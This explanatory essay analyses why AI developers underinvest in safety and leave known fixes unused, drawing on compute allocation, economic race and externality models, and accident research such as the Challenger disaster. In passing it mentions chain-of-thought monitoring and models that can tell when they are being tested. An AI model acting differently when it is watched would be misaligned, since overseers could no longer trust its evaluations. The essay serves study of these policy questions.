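# Why AI companies underinvest in safety and leave known safety improvements unused

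## What counts as safety resources, and the ways a known fix can go unused

AI safety is the work of making AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or their developers losing control of them. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have safety teams and have published many safety techniques, but they do not fully apply all of them. Critics also accuse the companies of spending too little on finding better techniques, which the companies dispute.

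Safety resources are the compute (the processing power of AI chips), staff, money and calendar time that a company gives to making its systems less likely to cause harm. Capability work, which is research and engineering that aims to make models able to do more, uses the same resources, and compute is the scarcest of them.

### One model, from raw data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a large international group of experts, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice and need different mixes of data, labour and compute. The safety work also changes from stage to stage.

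Developers begin by collecting and cleaning the text, images and other material used to train the model. At this stage they can remove dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons. This takes mostly staff time, plus some compute to run the filters. It has to happen before training, because a company that filters the data later must train the model again. Timing matters even more for open-weight models, whose internal parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) singles out training data as a choice that the developer cannot revise once the weights are public.

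In the next stage, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Safety staff can test the partly trained model for dangerous abilities, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, and guard its weights against theft. The tests need a small share of the chips, but acting on a bad result may mean stopping the run, which would delay the model.

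Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes it reaches. Developers use it both to make models better at mathematics and code and to make them refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues rate this stage as moderately heavy on compute and very heavy on labour, so the main constraint is staff time. An engineer who spends a month building exercises that reward honest reports of failure can't spend that month building exercises that reward better code.

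The company's own staff may now start using the model, often to write software or help with research, before customers have access. One safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions to spot misbehavior. It uses compute for inference (running a trained model), and someone has to investigate the alarms. A company can also wait before using the model. Anthropic plans to leave 14 days between finishing a model and using it to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders see little of this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relays a suggestion that companies adopt rules for internal use modelled on those for nuclear research and new medical devices.

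Testing before release overlaps with internal use. Staff and outside experts try to make the model behave harmfully, measure how much it could help an attacker, and check whether its safeguards work. This takes people and chips, but time is the resource under most pressure, because the company earns nothing from customers on the model during testing. The company reports the results in a system card, the safety report published with a new model.

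Many companies have also written down in advance how they should respond to such results. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules requiring stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. The responses in these frameworks range from limiting access to pausing development. A release gate is a rule that forbids further training or release until the model meets a safety condition. Either the company or a regulator can decide whether a model passes the gate.

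To release the model, developers build it into a product and may add safety classifiers, which are smaller models or detectors that screen what the main model receives, produces or computes. A company pays to clean data once per model, but it pays to run a classifier every time the product is used. If a hypothetical company spent $2 billion a year on serving customers and its classifiers added 5 percent, they would cost $100 million a year, and more as the product grew. The safety tax of a safety technique, also called the alignment tax, is the extra compute it uses and any speed, model performance or sales lost by using it. After release, staff look for misuse and update the safeguards.

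Anyone adding up safety resources has to decide which stage of an AI system's development to start from. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the writing on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, for concentrating on deployment and largely neglecting development. Makers of aircraft engines treat the tests before release as one step among many. If a count of AI safety resources started with pre-release tests, it would leave out data filtering and most of the training work, where developers make some of the most lasting choices.

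### Who shares out the chips and the engineers

Senior executives usually decide how to allocate compute, and teams come to them with requests. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described his company's process in a podcast interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. Beyond that, each team explains what it would do with more chips, and the people at the meeting discuss the return on investment. Rao did not say in that account whether safety research has its own minimum.

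Other companies have their own ways of allocating computing power. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for directing compute to its most important priorities, in an article The Star ran as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). But co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides that process for favored projects, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

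These accounts mostly concern research in general, and they cover how a safety team has to ask for resources more than how often it gets them. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also rejected the suggestion that products had crowded out long-term research, and told The Irish Times that such research still takes most of the company's compute. But a project can easily be long-term without being about safety, or the reverse.

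Safety research competes directly with other uses of compute because the chips are interchangeable. Anthropic uses the same three families of chips to develop models, speed up its own staff's work and serve customers. Rao remarked that the compute its employees use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if it went to customers instead. So even when a company already owns the hardware, a safety experiment displaces sales or a training run. Big training runs also take compute away from other research. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter.

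When a company ranks requests for resources by return, safety work will probably be hard to rank, because a better coding model brings in revenue while the benefit of a working safeguard is that something did not happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would say that this understates the commercial value of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that job candidates and sometimes customers choose a company for its responsible practices, and that rivals then copy those practices. He grants that commercial competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

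Engineers can move between capabilities and safety work nearly as easily as chips can. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making a model's behavior accord with human values), security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. People who can build capabilities can evidently build safeguards too, so a company that is short of safety staff may have chosen to assign its engineers to other work.

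### Work that serves both purposes

Some work makes a model both safer and more capable. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and it is also less likely to delete a customer's files when asked only to sort them. Training a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information also makes it both safer and more capable.

Every count of safety resources is open to dispute because it depends on which work is counted as safety. If a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work only on safety and 150 train models to follow instructions, safety gets 5 percent of the staff without the 150 and 20 percent with them. Neither figure is dishonest. Anyone who publishes an estimate of safety staffing has to make a similar choice.

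Companies have a reasonable case for the higher figure, since preventing a harm is just as useful when the motive is profit. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay that sets out its author's intuitions, holds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they comply with their specifications. If so, a narrow count leaves out a good part of what makes models safer. The essay also says that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes of more capable models. And a critic can fairly answer that companies would have done the profitable work anyway. Spending on safeguards that bring in no sales is a better measure of how much a company will give up for safety, though a worse measure of how safe its models are.

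### Too little research, or too little use of it

People often conflate two complaints. The first is that safety research gets too few resources, so nobody knows how to prevent certain harms. The second is that companies don't use techniques that already exist. These are separate problems, because a company could spend heavily on research and never use the results, or do no research and adopt everything that others publish.

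In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the science on child safety and sexual images made without consent as comparatively mature. They see the main obstacles there in standards, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. But for the oversight of very capable systems they call for new methods, such as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

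Underinvestment in safety research and failure to use known fixes need different evidence. A count of safety papers helps measure the state of research but shows little about whether anyone uses it, and a single neglected safeguard doesn't prove that research is underfunded. Research can be expanded with grants and chips, while adoption takes something more like authority, rules or customer demand. Between research and adoption, someone also has to do the tedious engineering that makes a laboratory result run reliably for millions of users, which researchers and product teams may each regard as outside their job.

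In the complaint that companies leave known safety improvements unused, a "known safety improvement" means a technique or practice that had been shown to reduce some risk and was available to the company at the time. This excludes promising ideas that nobody has tried on a large model and methods that appeared only after the release.

The complaint about research needs a benchmark. Underinvestment is spending less than some stated amount, and people have at least three amounts in mind.

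One benchmark is the level of safety spending that would be best for society, where one more dollar would prevent only a dollar's worth of harm, counting harm to everyone and not just to the company. It matters most and is the hardest to quantify, because people disagree about how large and how likely the worst harms are.

Another test is whether the company kept its promises. A company that promises nothing passes automatically, and a vague promise can be hard to check. For example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to a team working on controlling future, very powerful systems. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether this meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end.

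The remaining benchmark is expert advice. The Singapore group wants investment in safety research to keep pace with advances in capability. More than 100 people contributed, including some from the leading developers, so the advice does not come only from the companies' critics. But "keep pace" does not set a specific amount, and many of those who ask for more safety research are paid to do it, so they have a financial interest in the recommendation.

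Measuring safety spending in dollars can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it as a share of total spending. Suppose a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $200 million in a year when its total spending goes from $1 billion to $4 billion. It has kept a promise to double the safety budget, but safety's share has fallen from 10 percent to 5, which looks like failing to keep pace. We can't tell from either figure whether $200 million is enough for society.

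### Five reasons a known fix goes unused

When a company doesn't use a known safety improvement that it could use, it is usually for one or more of the following reasons. The examples are invented.

1. It costs too much. A company leaves out a second safety classifier because it would add half a second to every reply.
2. Nobody owns it or has the authority to require it. A research team builds a detector for hijacked accounts, but the product team need not install it and has other work to do.
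3. Those in charge think the risk is low. Executives skip a safeguard against questions about poisons because they believe the model adds nothing to a library book.
4. It conflicts with another goal. Storing all conversations would help staff to catch misuse, but the company has promised its business customers to store none.
5. People doubt that it works. Engineers pass over a training method because its only good results come from much smaller models.

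Cost includes calendar time, so a test that a company drops to meet a launch date belongs under cost. Cost is hard to separate from perceived risk. An executive who expects a $10 million safeguard to prevent $1 million of harm will find it too expensive, while one who expects it to prevent $1 billion of harm will find it cheap. Someone who says that a fix was too expensive may therefore have rejected it mainly because they thought the model posed little danger.

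A company can have good reasons to leave a fix unused. Doubts about the method are sometimes correct, the risk is sometimes low, and a fix may intrude on customers' privacy.

The most useful way to sort the reasons is by whether a bigger budget would help. If the invented companies doubled their safety spending, they could afford the second classifier. But the detector would still have no owner, the executives would still trust their comparison with the library book, and the promise to store no conversations would still be in force. Doubt about the training method is in between, because more money and chips could make it possible to test the method on a large model, if someone wanted to know the answer.

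## Economic models of how much a company spends on safety

Economists have simple models of how much a company would spend on safety if it counted only its own costs and losses, and of how much spending would be best for everyone. Comparing the two amounts helps in judging whether a company's safety budget is too small. The models are useful for working out what would lead a profit-seeking company to spend too little, and roughly how much each cause matters, but they can't show what any real company spends.

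### Harm that falls on outsiders

A company doesn't usually pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI while all three worked at OpenAI. For example, a court may buy software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, but if the software is biased, it hurts the defendants. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company.

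The effect is easy to calculate for an invented company. It can buy any number of units of safety, s, at a cost of c each. Without safety work, the chance of a disaster is p₀. Each unit removes the same proportion of the risk that is left, so after s units the chance is p₀e^(−ks), where k measures how effective a unit is. (With k = 1, a unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk.) If a disaster would cost the company L, it chooses s to minimize its spending plus its expected loss:

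cs + p₀e^(−ks)L

It keeps buying until a little more safety would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

s = (1/k) × ln(k × p₀ × L / c)

If k is 1, p₀ is 10 percent, c is $100 million, and a disaster would cost the company $5 billion, the company buys 1.61 units of safety for $161 million, which leaves a 2 percent risk. If the disaster would do $50 billion of harm in total, the best amount for society is 3.91 units, or $391 million, which leaves a 0.2 percent risk. The company therefore spends about two-fifths of the best amount for society and runs ten times the risk.

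The company has made no mistake from its own point of view, because spending the missing $230 million would reduce its expected losses by only $90 million. That spending would, however, reduce everyone's combined losses by $900 million.

Competition can widen the gap. If each unit of safety also delays the product, and losing its lead costs the company another $150 million, each unit effectively costs $250 million. The company then buys only 0.69 units, which leaves a 5 percent risk. Most of that $150 million is not a loss to society, because the sales go to a rival.

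| Case | Loss counted | Cost per unit | Units bought | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with no rivals | $5 billion | $100 million | 1.61 | 2% |
| All harm counted | $50 billion | $100 million | 3.91 | 0.2% |
| Company in a race | $5 billion | $250 million | 0.69 | 5% |

The answer also depends heavily on the initial risk, p₀, which nobody knows. If the executives of the company with no rivals think it is 1 percent, they will buy no safety, since even the first unit would cost more than it saves them. The best amount for society at that risk would still be 1.61 units. Outsiders have little chance to correct the executives' guess. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released. Some companies count only the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already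 pose, so when several companies release similar models, each one's addition can look small.

Better techniques can also reduce safety spending. With k = 2, the company with no rivals would spend $115 million instead of $161 million and reduce its risk to 1 percent. A company's safety budget can therefore fall without the company becoming more dangerous.

### Racing to be first

The $150 million figure for a lost lead is invented, and in reality how much a company loses by being cautious depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's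 safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete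 safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would be completely safe, while five teams would face a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five teams would cut that chance to 20 percent.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at e = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
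| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Knowing about capabilities usually increases the risk, because it shows teams when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is known, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so even two very capable teams are dangerous if they are close in capability. But when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams usually add risk, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

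In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because no one could tell how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with most new models, so the bottom row is probably the better guide.

In this model, the winner bears the full harm of a disaster, yet teams still risk one. So if the model is right, making companies pay for all the harm they do wouldn't be enough to stop a dangerous race.

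The model assumes a finish line, a prize that goes to one team, and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Askell and colleagues doubt some of these assumptions. AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to cut corners. Drug companies also race to market without a general collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

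### When rivals can trust each other to be careful

Companies have a collective action problem if they would all be better off being careful together, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues say a company "cooperates" when it keeps its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level, even if it competes on everything else. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains when everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for a company that cuts corners alone, and large losses when everyone cuts corners.

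An invented game between two companies shows how these fit together. If both are careful, each earns $10 billion, and if both cut corners, each earns $6 billion. If only one cuts corners, it earns $9 billion and the careful one earns $3 billion. Being careful then pays only for a company that is more than 75 percent sure the other will be careful too. Any one of these changes would lower the bar to 50 percent:

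- Both earn $12 billion when both are careful.
- A company that is careful alone earns $5 billion.
- A company that cuts corners alone earns $7 billion.
- Both earn $4 billion when both cut corners.

But if a company could gain $12 billion by being the only one to cut corners, no amount of trust between companies would be enough to prevent it. A fine or a safety standard can work by reducing that gain.

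Askell and colleagues also suggest joint research and more outside oversight of AI development. Oversight seems to conflict with the race model, in which it is usually dangerous for companies to know more about their rivals. The conflict mostly disappears if companies reveal their precautions but keep their progress secret, though in practice safety reports tend to disclose both. Fast progress is another obstacle, because companies that expect to deal with each other only once have less reason to cooperate.

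### Companies that build on someone else's model

Often one company trains an AI model and another builds a product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety data to train its model on. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, each firm adds safety training of its own, and the firms compete for customers.

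An accident, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, costs the firm money but the provider nothing directly. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's data helps every firm, but suits each firm's needs less well than that firm's own data.

Competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing from customers who only switch. In a rough example based on the paper's formulas, five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs halve whenever the safety data doubles. Each firm then aims for about 53 percent more safety data than is best for industry profit, but about 3 percent less than is best for "market welfare", which adds customers'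 gains from the products to the industry's profits. If the products' similarity were above about 0.6, the firms would aim for more safety data than is best for market welfare too. Neither benchmark counts the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The provider underinvests because it pays for safety before it negotiates fees, and then keeps only part of the benefit. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it keeps half. If doubling its safety data makes that data worth about 41 percent more to the firms (ρ = 0.5 in the paper's notation), the provider ends up with about a quarter of the data that would maximize everyone's joint profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider for more safety data, but each one bargains separately.

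This doesn't always make the finished products less safe. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they fill the gap completely, so five firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once. Products end up less safe only if the provider should have gone beyond the level of safety the firms aim for.

Tsoy then adds regulation:

- **A minimum standard for finished products** raises safety if it is stricter than what firms already choose, and it never makes the provider do less. If it is too strict, firms may give up on AI.
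- **A minimum standard for the provider's model** makes the provider do more, but firms respond by doing less. Final safety rises only if the standard exceeds the firms' own target. A moderate standard can still raise profits by reducing duplicated work.
- **Fines for accidents** increase safety spending and reduce profits.
- **Subsidies** can increase both, at the government's expense.

Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability has an uncertain effect because it encourages safety work if that work can prevent most of the losses, but it also makes the whole business less profitable.

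An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy's model doesn't have this effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition between firms. Two reasonable models give different results, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's results are about bad advice and toxic output, so they aren't evidence that competition makes companies careful about disasters.

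Unlike Tsoy's provider, which can charge the firms that benefit from its work, a company that invents a new safety method usually can't charge the rivals who copy it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies therefore do too little exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and mostly helps others. The problem is smaller when a company refines an existing method for its own product. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has a commercial interest in mandatory insurance, the paper's main proposal, but the point about copying is standard economics.

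### How much society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to estimate how much the world should pay to prevent an AI catastrophe, which none of the models above does. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000).

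Jones turns this into a model with the same exponential risk curve as the invented company's, except that part of the risk remains no matter how much is spent. In the main version, there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. This result gives no weight to future generations, and valuing them modestly raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

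| Change to the main version | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

The best share stays above 5 percent in all of these cases, but a larger change to a single assumption can reduce it to zero. This would happen if the initial risk were 0.1 percent or if spending were a fifth as effective.

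To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, such as an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, and there are no data on how much risk a dollar of spending removes. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised an early version of the model for its simplicity and stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs.

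One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Jones concludes that we are very likely spending too little on safety, though the paper doesn't measure current spending. The conclusion holds if the risk is roughly 1 percent and can be reduced to some degree. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller could reject the conclusion without disputing the model's equations.

The estimate is also for society as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any one company should spend. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would shift some of the cost back to the companies.

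### Whether customers and courts close the gap

Companies can fairly object that the hypothetical company's safety spending only reduces disasters, while real customers also pay for reliable products. Suppose each unit of safety also brings in $60 million in sales. The net cost of each unit then drops from $100 million to $40 million, and the company with no rivals buys 2.53 units, which lowers its risk to 0.8 percent instead of 2 percent, without any regulation.

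For this to work, customers must be able to see differences in safety, and the work they pay for must also prevent the disaster. Trout finds that the first condition often holds for everyday failures. Chatbots that make up facts annoy users, who can compare products, so a company that solved the problem would win a lot of business. But a company that prevents a rare disaster has little to show its customers. Business customers may also struggle to judge a complicated system, much as airline passengers can't check the software that helps fly the plane. The reply is therefore strong for reliability but weak for catastrophes, especially those whose victims aren't customers.

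Liability could make the company pay for outsiders' losses. If it expected to pay the full $50 billion, it would choose 3.91 units on its own, at least without a race. But if victims had only a 10 percent chance of winning in court, its expected loss would fall back to $5 billion. A company with only $5 billion in assets would also act as if the loss were $5 billion, because it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

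Trout asked whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but many start-ups couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from their investors. These findings are based on mid-2025 finances and are already dated. Trout came to think that inability to pay was a smaller problem than competition and overconfidence. A start-up that has to grow quickly to keep its investors may worry more about falling behind next year than about a rare disaster.

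Reputation can also make companies careful, but companies in the same industry partly share a reputation. A company that takes fewer precautions can free-ride on the others' good name until something goes wrong. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had an accident in 1979, the whole US nuclear industry suffered. The nuclear companies responded by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer came to require membership. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it began only after an accident, and federal regulators who could revoke licenses backed it.

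### Staying at the frontier to pay for safety

A company that cares about safety can also argue that it must move fast because a less careful company will take its place if it falls behind. It would then lose its influence over rivals and governments, its access to the most capable models to study, and the revenue that pays for its safety research. On this view, some spending on capability work counts as spending on safety.

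A careful company that cuts some precautions to compete with a less careful rival may lower the overall risk of disaster, depending on how much the cuts raise its own risk and its chance of leading. Suppose that only the leading company can cause a disaster, and that the rival would run a 5 percent risk if it led. With full precautions, the careful company would run a 0.2 percent risk if it led, but it has only a 40 percent chance of leading, so the overall risk is 3.08 percent. Now suppose that cutting some precautions raises its chance of leading to 60 percent. The overall risk falls to 2.6 percent if the company's own risk rises to 1 percent, but increases to 3.2 percent if its own risk rises to 2 percent.

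The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't react. In the race model, an extra team usually increases the risk, because the others cut their precautions too. A company that thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe has high enmity (e), which makes teams in that model take more risks. Askell and colleagues point out that a company could even release a system it considers worse than no system at all, if it thought the rival's would be worse still. Two companies could each reason this way about the other, though at most one could be right about which is more careful.

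The argument also depends on the company using its lead to improve safety. A company loses less by being cautious when its lead is larger, so one that intends to use its lead this way should slow down more when it is further ahead. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up time for safeguards, but a single delay can't show whether the company gives up more time as its lead grows.

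## What accident and management research says about known fixes left undone

Companies often pass up cheap, profitable fixes, although the economic models in the previous section assume that a company pays for any safeguard that saves it more than it costs. In the 1990s, a team at BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, stopped the plant from burning off butane. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known for eight years about the waste and how to stop it.

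Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, attributed the delay to staff believing they had no time or resources for improvements. The paper draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and cars. Companies could easily find good techniques, but most gained little from them, whichever they chose.

### The capability trap

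Repenning and Sterman call the usual pattern the capability trap. "Capability" here means how much an organization gets out of an hour's work, not what an AI model can do. This capability builds slowly through maintenance, training and better methods, and it decays without them.

The trap begins when a team misses its target and managers demand more output. People work longer hours until they can't add any more, then spend less time on maintenance and improvement. Output rises, because a neglected process keeps working well for a while. Later the process decays and output drops. Managers then demand more again, which leaves the team even less time to repair what it neglected.

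Suppose ten people at an AI company run safety tests on new models. Each spends 30 hours a week running tests and 10 hours maintaining them, for example by replacing questions that have leaked into the training data. An hour of testing produces one reliable result, so the team produces 300 a week. To meet a launch date, the team stops maintenance and spends all 400 hours a week on testing. From then on, the number of reliable results per hour of testing falls by 5 percent each week.

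In the first week, the team produces 400 results. By week 7 it produces 294, although everyone now tests full time, and by week 13 it has produced fewer results in total than if it had kept up the maintenance. Going back to the old routine in week 7 would first cut output to 221 a week. If maintenance then closed 5 percent of the remaining gap each week, output would take about 50 weeks to return to 294. A manager with another launch coming up will be tempted to put off resuming maintenance.

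This team can at least see its output falling. But a safety test that no longer measures safety well may keep producing good scores because the model has seen the questions before, so nobody will have a reason to investigate.

Managers also tend to draw the wrong conclusion when pressure raises output. Repenning and Sterman give the example of managers who need six more hours of productive work a week from each person. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from time for improvement work. The managers see only the six extra hours, conclude that people had been slacking, and press harder next time. Staff respond by hiding problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Companies also promote people who rescue late projects over people who prevent the problems that make projects late.

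A bigger budget may not get known fixes done. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the best companies in its industry, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. Its mechanics were busy repairing breakdowns that planned maintenance would have prevented. An AI company's safety budget could likewise be large because most of it goes to responding to incidents that known fixes would have prevented.

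Getting out of the trap usually makes things worse at first. At the Lima refinery, maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months of an improvement program. Du Pont prepared its staff for this with a game in which players ran a simulated plant. Maintenance costs fell an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted its program by the end of 1993, and rose 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Plants weren't randomly assigned to the program, so better-run plants may have been quicker to join. This is still better evidence than most in this field, because it compares similar plants and doesn't work backward from a disaster.

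### Drift toward the edge of safe operation

The capability trap explains why one team neglects its own work. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how a whole organization can become less safe without anyone deciding to make it so.

Rasmussen describes work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, a workload that staff won't accept, and the point beyond which accidents happen. Managers try to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work toward the accident boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while they last.

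Layers of protection can hide this drift. When one layer stops working, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody notices the failure. For example, an AI company might screen its model's answers with a safety classifier and have staff review suspicious accounts. One team loosens the classifier because customers complain about false alarms, and relies on the reviewers to catch what it misses. Another team cuts the number of reviewers because the classifier catches most cases. Each change would be reasonable if the other safeguard had stayed as it was.

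Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each tried to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen offered a way to interpret accidents like this, but did not estimate how fast organizations drift or how many do.

On this view, adding safety margin helps little, because the same pressures wear it away. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it. That would be hard in AI, where researchers often don't know where the boundary is.

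### How surviving a risk makes it look acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. It broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

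In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA managers had followed the agency's rules when they approved the Challenger launch, but that over the years NASA had come to consider more damage to the boosters normal. Vaughan had initially accepted the usual explanation, that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but rejected it based on an archive of more than 200,000 documents.

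The engineers had predicted no damage. When a booster came back damaged, they treated it as a heightened risk, looked for a local cause, fixed it, and judged the risk acceptable. Most flights came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm the fix. When new damage appeared, they compared it to the damage they had already accepted rather than to the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

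A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a practice has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each time, an organization that uses it 20 times still has a 67 percent chance of avoiding one.

NASA also had the information it needed before the accident, but the engineers had never compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches. Two investigators who weren't engineers did so afterward and found a clear link.

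Greater liability changes the decision of a manager who weighs profits against deaths, but Vaughan's findings suggest that it may do little to deter one who sincerely believes the launch is safe and so doesn't expect to pay. Knowing about this problem may not be enough to prevent it either. Vaughan published a book on Challenger in 1996, but NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the investigators of that accident reached similar conclusions.

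### Two applications to AI developers

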